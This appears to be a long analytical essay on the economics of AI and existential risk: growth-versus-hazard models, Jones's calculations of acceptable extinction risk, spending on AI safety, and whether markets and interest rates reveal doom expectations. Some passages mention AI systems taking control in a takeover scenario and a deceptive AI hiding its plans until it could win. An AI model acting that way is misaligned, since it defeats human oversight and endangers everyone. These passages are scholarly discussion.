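In his simulation, humanity had a 19.3 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from the present. When he doubled population growth from 1 percent a year to 2 percent for 30 years, which speeds up innovation in the model, the chance rose to 20.8 percent. The hazard climbed faster at first, so people living through the period, and even hundreds of years later, would have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous, when it had actually brought society to the safer part of the curve sooner. A temporary boom followed by an equal slowdown lowered the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, since it raised the danger without leaving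 anyone permanently richer.

Matt Clancy, who has studied the model, cites some evidence that rich societies do turn toward safety. Medical research has taken up a growing share of research spending, and American companies' costs of complying with health, safety and environmental rules have risen sharply since 1970. But medical care mostly protects the people who buy it, while measures to prevent extinction, such as screening DNA orders, protect everyone. Similarly, rich countries have cleaned up much of the smoke their own citizens breathe, but global carbon dioxide emissions, which affect everyone, have kept growing. Aschenbrenner recognized that countries probably spend too little on existential safety, and treated his results as the best an impatient public might manage.

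The philosopher David Thorstad also objected that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, so a model in which consumption causes the danger may miss them (described in Harris 2023, *Summary*). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced the original model with one in which technology itself raises the hazard.

### When going faster is safer

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, and Aschenbrenner began with a simple case in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level brings dangers, such as knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and protections, such as vaccines. Total risk is the sum of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time people spend there. If humanity must pass through three 50-year stages before it reaches safety, with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 percent a year, its chance of getting through is about 84 percent.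 Moving twice as fast raises that chance to about 92 percent.

Stopping progress is the worst choice in this case, because even a small risk of catastrophe is fatal if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The risk was probably lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of the standoffs would go wrong.

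This reasoning assumes that a safe stage exists. To explain why one might, they added a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for disease monitoring. In their illustration, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but giving up 10 percent of potential consumption cuts it by 19 percent. The planner accepts the danger while people are poor and reduces it once they are rich. Assuming a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, they found that the hazard peaks around 2049 and that humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead would add only about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

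The figure is 65 percent here but was 19 percent in the 2019 version, even though both assume a hazard of 0.1 percent today, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The direction of the effect is more interesting, and it depends on a few assumptions.

The argument that faster progress makes civilization safer assumes, among other things, that safety improves along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves only with the passage of time, as it might if institutions needed a fixed number of years to learn. In one version, technology grows slowly and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology speeds up enough and safety does not, the chance falls to zero. Anyone who thinks that research on controlling AI takes time, however rich society becomes, should take this case seriously.

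They also assume that the planner chooses well. Their footnotes cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think the estimate omits a lot of relevant spending, but they also cite a paper arguing that actual policy is far from the best available. A reader discussing the 2019 version in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested flattening the curve by spending more on safety without changing growth. If current spending is as low as Ord's estimate suggests, spending more on safety would probably do more good than hurrying over the peak.

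The assumption that matters most for AI is that the danger comes from having a technology. It may instead come from developing one, as when a laboratory first switches on a system that nobody understands. Charles Jones has compared this to Russian roulette, in which the danger depends on how many times people pull the trigger. If humanity is going to run a given set of dangerous experiments, running them sooner does not change the total risk. Running several at once may increase it, and the safest course is to stop before the dangerous ones.

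In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine both kinds of danger and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." That rate depends on how large each danger is. Suppose, for example, that existing technologies create a danger of 0.1 percent a year, and experiments add a danger that quadruples whenever the speed of progress doubles. Total risk is lowest at the speed where both dangers are equal. If experiments at today's speed add only 0.025 percent a year, progress should go twice as fast. If they add 0.4 percent, it should go half as fast. Deciding whether to speed up therefore requires estimates of both dangers, and Cowen says nobody has numbers of that kind.

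Enthusiasts have drawn stronger conclusions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), written for business readers, says that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Yet the same article quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner saying that faster growth can increase the danger from experiments. They had also warned in 2024 that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since in their model the world becomes safe largely because richer people regulate more strictly. They mentioned Marc Andreessen as someone who might want the opposite conclusion.

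### Clancy's study of science and engineered viruses

In a study for Open Philanthropy, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) imagines a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions work better and succeeds. People become healthier and richer sooner, but terrorists may also learn sooner how to engineer a virus deadlier than any in nature, and the harm could outweigh the gains.

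Clancy first estimated the benefits of science by converting its effects on income and health into a common measure of welfare. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science did about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to a person who earns $50,000 a year. He then assumed that in the near future, advances in biology will cause a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a man-made pandemic. He calls the period after the jump the "time of perils." Faster science brings both the benefits and the jump sooner.

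He estimated the danger using the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. Half were superforecasters, who had predicted short-term events well, and half were experts on the risks. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The table gives their median final forecasts of the probability that a pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

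| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups expected the danger from engineered pathogens to overtake the danger from the others, which fits Clancy's assumption of a jump.

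Clancy found that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, faster science would be worthwhile unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 percent of the population every year. With 8 billion people, that is 12 million deaths a year, roughly equivalent to the worst period of Covid continuing permanently. Both groups of forecasters expected far fewer. The result held when he changed his assumptions about population growth, the health benefits of science and when the danger would begin.

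The risk of extinction can reverse the answer, because extinction would also destroy everything that might have come later. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' forecasts, one version of the model implies that speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold rises in proportion to the fall in risk, it would be around 14,000 years with the superforecasters' forecasts. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would therefore favor faster science whichever group is right, while someone who cares equally about people in the far future might oppose it even at the lower risk.

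Clancy leaned toward the superforecasters. Their past success is a reason to listen to them, but it came on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The tournament also ended in 2022, before ChatGPT, so neither group could account for later advances in AI's laboratory knowledge. Clancy cites research suggesting that a lack of skilled people has held back bioweapons programs more than a lack of materials has. If so, AI tutoring could make the danger larger than either group expected.

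The value of faster science also depends on what ends the time of perils. If science itself ends the danger, through vaccines or early detection, then speeding up science shortens the period of exposure, as in Aschenbrenner's model. But AI might provide the defenses independently of academic science. In that case, delaying the discoveries that terrorists need could prevent their attacks altogether, and a philanthropist who funded faster science would have helped the terrorists get ahead of the defenders.

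### Whether either result applies to AI

Clancy deliberately left out the dangers of AI itself because he was studying money for academic science, and private companies make most of the progress in AI. His estimate that science does 70 times as much good as a cash gift is therefore no evidence for spending more on powerful AI. As with science, whether that spending does good depends mostly on the odds of extinction and on how much the distant future is worth.

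Pethokoukis applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to AI. He writes that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. This is right if the danger comes from the years spent on each step, as when terrorists can use a half-finished technology before anyone has built defenses. If the danger comes from taking the step, people face the same ten dangers at either speed, and going faster leaves them less time between steps to learn from mistakes. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" among the dangers that come from taking a step, and said the effect of speed on such dangers is ambiguous.

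Their main results also concern a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the danger speeds up together, whereas AI companies are speeding up one technology much faster than most others. AI may help with the others, for instance by finding vaccines, but a country could also slow down the riskiest AI research while speeding up medicine, energy and everything else. The model gives no reason to oppose that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favor well-targeted measures against risk that do little harm to progress in general.

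Wealth may grow too slowly to protect people from AI. Jones and Tonetti's central forecast was that AI would make people 13 percent richer in 2060 than they would otherwise be. Under Aschenbrenner's original assumptions, a 13 percent rise in consumption from today's level would raise the value of a year of life from 4 times consumption to about 4.4 times. This would hardly change how much people would pay for safety, and an AI able to help with a biological attack could exist decades before 2060. Explosive growth would make people rich enough much sooner, but would leave them only a few years to turn their wealth into working defenses.

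Rivalry could weaken the effect further. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, pointed out that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while their citizens grew richer. People who want to stay ahead of China in AI give a similar reason for accepting risks.

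The model also assumes that people will decide how much to spend on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes its setting as an economy "with humans still in charge." If AI systems took control, it would no longer matter that people are willing to pay more to stay alive as they get richer.

Someone who accepts all this might still doubt that slowing AI would achieve much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, gives a formula for how long a developer would delay a given ability by putting a smaller share of its resources into research. If those resources triple every year and progress is proportional to the amount put into research, halving the share would delay an ability that was two years away by only about seven months, because the growth in resources soon makes up for the cut. The value of that delay depends on what safety researchers could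 do in the extra time.

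## Stagnation and how much risk faster growth is worth

Slowing AI down deprives people of any benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Progress writers tend to consider this loss large, because they think the economy has been disappointing for about fifty years and that AI may change that.

### The evidence for stagnation

In *The Great Stagnation*, Tyler Cowen pointed out that the median American family's income, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose only about 22 percent over the next 31 years. He argued that the country had already picked its "low-hanging fruit," by which he meant free land, the great inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and the many bright children who had never been to high school. Family income is only a rough measure of technological progress, because families got smaller and the rich took a growing share of the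 gains.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, used a better measure, total factor productivity, which is the part of growth that extra workers, schooling and equipment do not explain. By Gordon's estimate, it rose nearly three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as it has since, despite a revival around 2000 when offices adopted computers and the internet. He argued that electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. He did not expect AI to change the pattern, because computers had been replacing jobs gradually for decades without speeding up growth.

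In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. The doubling continued through the period they studied, but by the end it required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution fell by about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades. Sustaining the doubling for another four decades at the same rate of decline would take more than 300 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

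As the blog Nintil points out, this is evidence that steady progress takes more and more research effort, not that progress has slowed. An economy can keep up its pace for a long time by hiring more researchers, but the number of people who can do research is limited, so the growing need for them eventually becomes a problem. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, found the same rise in required effort in other fields.

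Companies could copy AI researchers, so the finding that worries people about stagnation is also one of the best reasons to want powerful AI.

### What a delay would cost

The financial cost of delaying AI depends on how much AI would raise growth. If it would raise growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, as Cowen expects, a ten-year delay would leave people about 5 percent poorer than they would otherwise have been. If it would raise growth to 10 percent, the same delay would leave them with less than half the income. Cowen wants to go ahead with AI, but on his own forecast the financial cost of a delay would be fairly small.

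The people who expect rapid AI progress therefore expect to lose more income by waiting, yet they are often the ones who recommend it. They can accept this loss because they assume, as Jason Crawford has said of effective altruists, that progress will continue whatever anyone does. In his letters with Collier, Crawford described effective altruists as hoping to gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction. On that view, a delay only postpones the benefits.

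Crawford thinks a society that stops progressing may not start again. He blames much of the recent stagnation on public attitudes, and complained to Collier that effective altruists rarely discuss them. He cited the San Francisco crowd that set fire to a driverless Waymo car to argue that some people oppose a technology outright and will use any pause to end it. If a five-year pause has a 20 percent chance of turning into a fifty-year freeze, the average delay is 14 years, 10 of which come from the possible freeze.

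The worry about freezing a technology is reasonable for nuclear power, where costs rose and construction nearly stopped in the United States for decades. It is harder to apply to AI now, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and several countries want to lead. If a pause covered only some companies or countries, the others could keep developing AI, so the pause would be unlikely to freeze the technology but might not make anyone much safer. A pause strict enough to hold everywhere would need institutions that could also keep it going too long.

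Collier said she sometimes hears AI safety researchers ask whether, by their principles, people should have delayed the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Delaying the Industrial Revolution would have meant that more generations lost over 40 percent of their children. Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if AI would speed up medicine. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI halved death rates, up to 30 million more people would die for each year of delay. Charles Jones, who worked on the Moore's law study, has calculated how much risk is worth taking for AI, counting both the money and the lives.

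### Jones's rule for a one-time gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises the growth of consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year. Using it carries a one-time chance, d, that it kills everyone immediately. Let U be the value of the whole future, with death counted as zero. Going ahead is better when

(1 − d) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

so the largest risk worth taking is

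d* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

If the future is worth 95 without AI and 100 with it, a risk of up to 5 percent is worth taking.

The result depends on how much people value getting richer compared with staying alive. Jones starts from the value that American policymakers put on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to that value, which can grow without limit.

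Most economists think the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than that. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast it falls, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption adds half a unit, the next adds a quarter, and no amount of consumption can raise the value above 7.

The table shows the largest extinction risk that Jones found worth taking. In the "infinite income" columns, AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. Halving the death rate means cutting it from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200.

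| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With logarithmic utility, the gains from 10 percent growth are worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, which is 7.1 percent when γ is 2. In that case, infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, a gain of about 14 percent of the new value. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would have brought people closer to that limit anyway, and with Jones's discounting this halves the advantage of reaching it at once.

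Longer life raises the cutoff for acceptable AI risk much more than money does, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and adds the 1 percent death rate. At a total of 2 percent, a steady yearly benefit is worth 50 times one year's benefit. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises the multiple to about 67, which alone justifies a risk of about 25 percent. In Jones's model, people should care only about their total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI.

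He also worked out a version in which AI adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction in each year of use. People should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the extra growth no longer justifies the risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33 percent. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should not start at all under either utility function.

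Jones found the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite income. If he is right, growth in consumption is a poor reason to risk extinction. That weakens a common argument in the progress movement, that AI is worth great danger because it would end stagnation. The argument from medicine is stronger, but it depends on a very large gain in health. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, the longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 5 percent. Drug approvals are slow, as Cowen points out, so AI could design many drugs without lowering the death rate much for years.

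### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He compares the risk with that of Covid. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that would kill around 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

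In his baseline, he assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He again values a life at $10 million, and he places no value on future generations. He concludes from these numbers that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

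Checking this in dollars gives a different answer. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or roughly $88,000 per person at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. Each person's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. So the recommended spending costs more than twice what the reduction in risk is worth. The March 2025 draft seems to weigh ten years of spending as though it cost only one year's consumption.

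Correcting for this makes large spending harder to justify but not unreasonable. Under Jones's other assumptions, no spending is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year.

He also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raised his baseline from 15.8 percent of GDP to 29.5 percent. These results have the same problem as the baseline, so they are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a budget.

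The estimate depends heavily on how much spending reduces AI risk, which Jones had to guess. His formula also assumes that the first billion dollars does as much good as the next billion. That is probably wrong for a small field, where the first grants usually go to the most promising ideas. A few tens of billions of dollars a year might therefore be a good investment even if 15.8 percent of GDP is not.

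### Growiec and Prettner's stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, applies much the same rule as Jones and reaches a far more cautious conclusion. It compares a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and growth rises to as much as 40 percent, and asks how much risk a well-meaning planner would accept for the faster growth. Growiec and Prettner think growth that fast requires a takeover, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow everything down.

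In their preferred case, where γ is 1.5, growth reaches 30 percent and people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to about 45 percent. They also consider a takeover that is certain to lead to extinction eventually. When γ is 1.5, the planner would go ahead only if humanity had at least 196 years left, compared with 42 years under logarithmic utility. Few people would likely accept certain extinction within their children's lifetimes in exchange for wealth, which is another reason to distrust the logarithmic version.

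The 0.28 percent limit depends on an implausibly high value for current consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that makes life worth living, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at about a dollar a year. When people consume that many times the minimum, extra consumption is worth almost nothing to them, so almost no risk is worth taking. With γ at 1.5, their numbers imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Using Jones's figure with the rest of their assumptions would raise the limit to about 16 percent.

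This supports one of Pethokoukis's objections to an earlier version of the paper. He complained that its conclusions depended on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove, and that changing them slightly would change the advice. He also thought the economists were too dismissive of other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that advanced AI might help prevent. In the current version, Growiec and Prettner respond that AI could also make those dangers worse, and that the risk from an uncontrolled AI is probably far larger than the risks it might reduce. The second claim assumes much of what optimists dispute.

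They also estimate that, with logarithmic utility and their other preferred assumptions, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds if the economy grows 30 percent a year. People living on an eighth of what they could otherwise consume would be about seven years behind, although they would be very poor for the first few years. So in this model a 10 percent chance of extinction is about as bad as a seven-year delay in the benefits of AI.

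Pethokoukis thought the best use of the paper was to support some increase in safety research, and he suggested a federally funded moonshot. Growiec and Prettner go much further. Based on their calculations, they favor not building the technology unless it is almost completely safe.

### What the calculations leave out

Jones compares using AI now with never using it. That is a reasonable starting point, but most people who want to slow AI down expect to use it later. He acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower.

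His assumptions can give a rough idea of how much lower the risk would have to be. Suppose γ is 2, AI makes everyone infinitely rich and halves the death rate, and the risk is 10 percent if people go ahead today. Waiting ten years would be just as good if the risk fell to about 4.5 percent by then. If research could cut it to 2 percent, waiting would be better. If it stayed at 10 percent, waiting would only delay the gains in wealth and health by ten years.

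Tom Houlden added a similar choice to Jones's model in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in his code had made it select a decent pause length instead of the best one. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Calculating how long to pause with a model requires an assumption about how quickly the risk will fall.

A pause may not lower the risk at all, because rivals may ignore it or because researchers may need to study more capable systems to learn how to control them. But if control mainly takes time and careful work, a pause of a few years could lower the risk a lot. Most of the disagreement about pausing is over how much it would lower the risk, and economic theory can't settle that.

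**Future generations.** Jones's main calculations discount the future, so people in later centuries count for little. When he discounts it much less and AI does not lengthen life, the largest risk worth taking for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if γ is 2, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends heavily on comparing AI now with AI never. If people could get the same medical advances a few decades later and more safely, later generations would lose very little from the delay and would have much more reason to want it.

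Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are the same for one person thinking only about their own survival, but many people consider extinction much worse because nobody would be left to recover or have children. Jones says that taking this view could lower the limits. Crawford told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist, and that he wants progress for himself and the people he cares about, now or in the future. Someone with those values, especially someone old or ill who hopes AI will cure them, might accept more risk than someone who tries to count everybody who could ever live.

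Jones's formula implies that poorer people would accept more risk for faster growth. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption to the average American, but only 2.5 times a year of their own consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If AI offered 10 percent growth at a risk of 2 percent a year, the poorer person would accept the gamble and the average American would refuse. This assumes that poorer people would get their share of the growth. Everyone would share the risk, but it is far from certain that everyone would share the growth.

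In practice, a few people may decide for everyone how much risk to take. Growiec and Prettner expect them to be political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who in their view seem unusually unafraid of existential risk and may feel that competition leaves them no choice. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) noted that logarithmic utility would justify a 33 percent risk and wondered whether "entrepreneurs are not very risk averse." Sincerely thinking a gamble is worthwhile does not give a founder the right to make it for 8 billion people.

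### Cowen on growth and the distant future

Before he wrote about AI, Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments*, which Stripe's publishing arm released in 2018, that societies should aim for the highest sustainable rate of economic growth while respecting human rights almost absolutely. He measures growth by what he calls Wealth Plus, which includes leisure, unpaid work and the environment as well as GDP. To show how much small differences add up, he writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

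He also rejects the idea that people's well-being matters less because they will live later. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death today would count for more than 130 deaths a century from now, and he sees no good reason to accept that. Giving the future nearly full weight makes growth more important, because its benefits compound for the people who come later, but it also makes extinction worse, because those people would never exist.

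How much extinction risk faster growth is worth depends on how long humanity is likely to last. Suppose every year of the future counts equally. If humanity has 700 years left, delaying the benefits of AI by ten years is at worst as bad as a 1.4 percent chance of extinction. If it has a million years left, the same delay is at worst as bad as a 0.001 percent chance, so almost any real reduction in the danger is worth waiting for. In talks, Cowen has suggested that humanity probably has centuries left, not millions of years, partly because he expects someone to use weapons of mass destruction eventually. A shorter future makes growth matter more relative to safety. But his estimate is a long-range forecast, and he has told people worried about AI that nobody can make forecasts of that kind.

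In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen accepts that small actions have consequences nobody can trace, and concludes that people should concentrate on benefits large enough to stand out despite that uncertainty. He thinks a higher growth rate qualifies. Preventing human extinction would qualify at least as easily, and he writes that people should worry more about how fragile civilization is. His standard is "sustainable" growth, so AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year but eventually killed everyone would not meet it.

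## What forecasts and market prices say about catastrophe

Any calculation of how much risk to accept for faster growth needs an estimate of that risk. Tyler Cowen won't give one, but he thinks people who give high estimates should be willing to bet on them. He also thinks financial markets already show that few investors share their view.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen was making this argument by October 2024. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he complained that effective altruists master the details of mosquito nets or asteroids, but that he had never met one who understood finance equally well. When he asked whether they had thought about shorting the market (betting that prices will fall), they gave answers such as "Why should I have to gamble?" Cowen replied that for people with their views, shorting would be hedging. He added that market prices "basically offer zero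 support" for predictions of doom.

In August 2026, Cowen made the challenge more specific in *Mistakes in financial economics*. He told worried people to buy puts that were well out of the money and to keep the rest of their savings in ordinary investments. A put lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. It is out of the money when that price is below the current one, which makes it cheap, but it pays well only if prices fall a long way. "No leverage required, just spend 5k or 10k a year on this," he wrote. Anyone who turned out to be wrong could think of the cost as "a mistaken insurance policy."

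Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and a one-year put that lets its owner sell at 70 costs 1. If the index falls to 40, the put is worth 30, so $5,000 of puts becomes $150,000. If the index stays above 70, the owner loses the $5,000.

Cowen gives little weight to the stocks that people worried about AI own, because someone who is completely wrong about doom can still earn a normal return on them. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. Few worried people seem to buy puts, so he suspects that deep down they don't expect AI to be so bad.

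### Why worried people buy stocks

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers wrote that a bet against the market would lose money in the more likely case of a boom, and that if AI killed everyone, nobody would be alive to collect.

Yglesias also thinks that worry about AI mostly leads to optimistic bets. Worried people have advised him to buy Nvidia stock, take a job at Anthropic for the equity, or buy out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off if the market rises a great deal. He argued that for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, Shapira (2026) put his own P(doom) at 50 percent but still recommended owning stocks, because he expects AI to be wonderful for the economy until it stops obeying people.

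These replies explain why worried people own stocks, but Cowen had told them to own puts as well. A better defense is based on the price of the puts. The put in the example above breaks even only if a crash that deep has at least a 1 in 30 chance each year. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster over twenty years adds only about half a percentage point a year to the ordinary odds of a crash, which makes a $1 put worth about 15 cents more. A 50 percent chance by 2050 adds nearly 3 points a year, which makes the put worth about 87 cents more. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder for Shapira to answer than for someone with a P(doom) of 10 percent.

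People buy insurance at worse than fair odds only because money will be worth more to them after a disaster. Money may not be worth more to them just before extinction. In 2024, Cowen suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering there in the few years left.

### Whether prices would fall first

A put option pays off only if the market drops while people are still alive to sell it. At the Roots of Progress conference in 2024, many people worried about AI told Cowen that there would be no warning, because a deceptive AI would hide its plans until it could win. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replied that they were predicting no more investors would be persuaded over the coming years. He asked why the evidence had convinced them if it would never convince anyone else.

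Cowen repeated the point in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruism movement, had said that nobody knows which stocks to short or when. Cowen replied that a risk confined to a few hard-to-identify stocks was not very systemic, and that buyers could renew short-lived puts without knowing the date. He is right that an index put removes the need to choose stocks, but renewal solves the timing problem only for someone who thinks the yearly odds justify the yearly cost.

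Cowen's question about evidence is a good one, but he assumes that investors who become worried will sell. By the autumn of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation had made many more people worry about AI. Yet even well-known short sellers were not ready to bet against AI, according to The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI*. Investors can also react late. American stocks reached a record on February 19, 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then fell by about a third in a month. But Covid also supports Cowen, since anyone who bought puts in January could have sold them at a profit.

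A falling market would not necessarily show that investors feared extinction either. When AI stocks later sold off, the critic Ed Zitron, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO 'Exit Liquidity'*, blamed shaky financing and a shortage of customers. Someone who had bought puts out of fear of extinction might have profited from that sell-off even if they were wrong about the risk.

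Stock prices can stay level even if investors take doom seriously. Suppose a company pays out all its profits, which grow 3 percent a year, and investors want an 8 percent return. They will pay 20 times next year's profit, which is 1 divided by 0.05, the difference between the two rates. If AI doubles profit growth to 6 percent but also brings a 3 percent yearly chance that everyone dies, the two changes cancel and the price is still 20 times profit. In his autumn discussion with the writer Robert Wright, Shapira argued that his own valuation, with doom included, was close to the market's, at about 20 times expected earnings. He conceded that Cowen had the stronger argument on interest rates.

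### A bet that the optimist pays in advance

Bryan Caplan, who like Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, bets against human extinction by paying a pessimist up front, who pays him back more if the world survives. He made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announced a second one, with Greg Colburn, on the same terms. Caplan gave Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030.

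If Colburn values a dollar now as much as a dollar in 2030, he expects to gain only if he thinks extinction by then is more likely than not. The bet would make no sense for someone with a P(doom) of 20 percent by 2100. This also answers much of Caplan's complaint that no pessimist he has met is borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, since most of them see a good chance of having to repay.

The bet is effectively a loan on which Colburn pays interest of over 19 percent a year after inflation. He can accept these terms only because he thinks he may never have to repay it. The same reasoning applies to ordinary interest rates.

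### What interest rates should do

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they thought AI would make people rich or kill them. Cowen excerpted their essay in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023).

To see why, consider what people would want in return for lending $100 for a year. They would rather have things now than later, so suppose they want an extra $1 for waiting. If there is a 2 percent chance that everyone will be dead when the loan comes due, they want about $2 more. They also want compensation if they expect to be richer next year, because the repayment will then mean less to them. With logarithmic utility, someone who is 2 percent richer values a dollar about 2 percent less, which adds another $2. In symbols,

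r ≈ ρ + h + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the yearly growth of consumption. As in Charles Jones's calculations, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and logarithmic utility means that γ is 1. The table shows the real interest rate when impatience is 1 percent.

| Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
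|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 0% | 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 10% | 13% | 23% |

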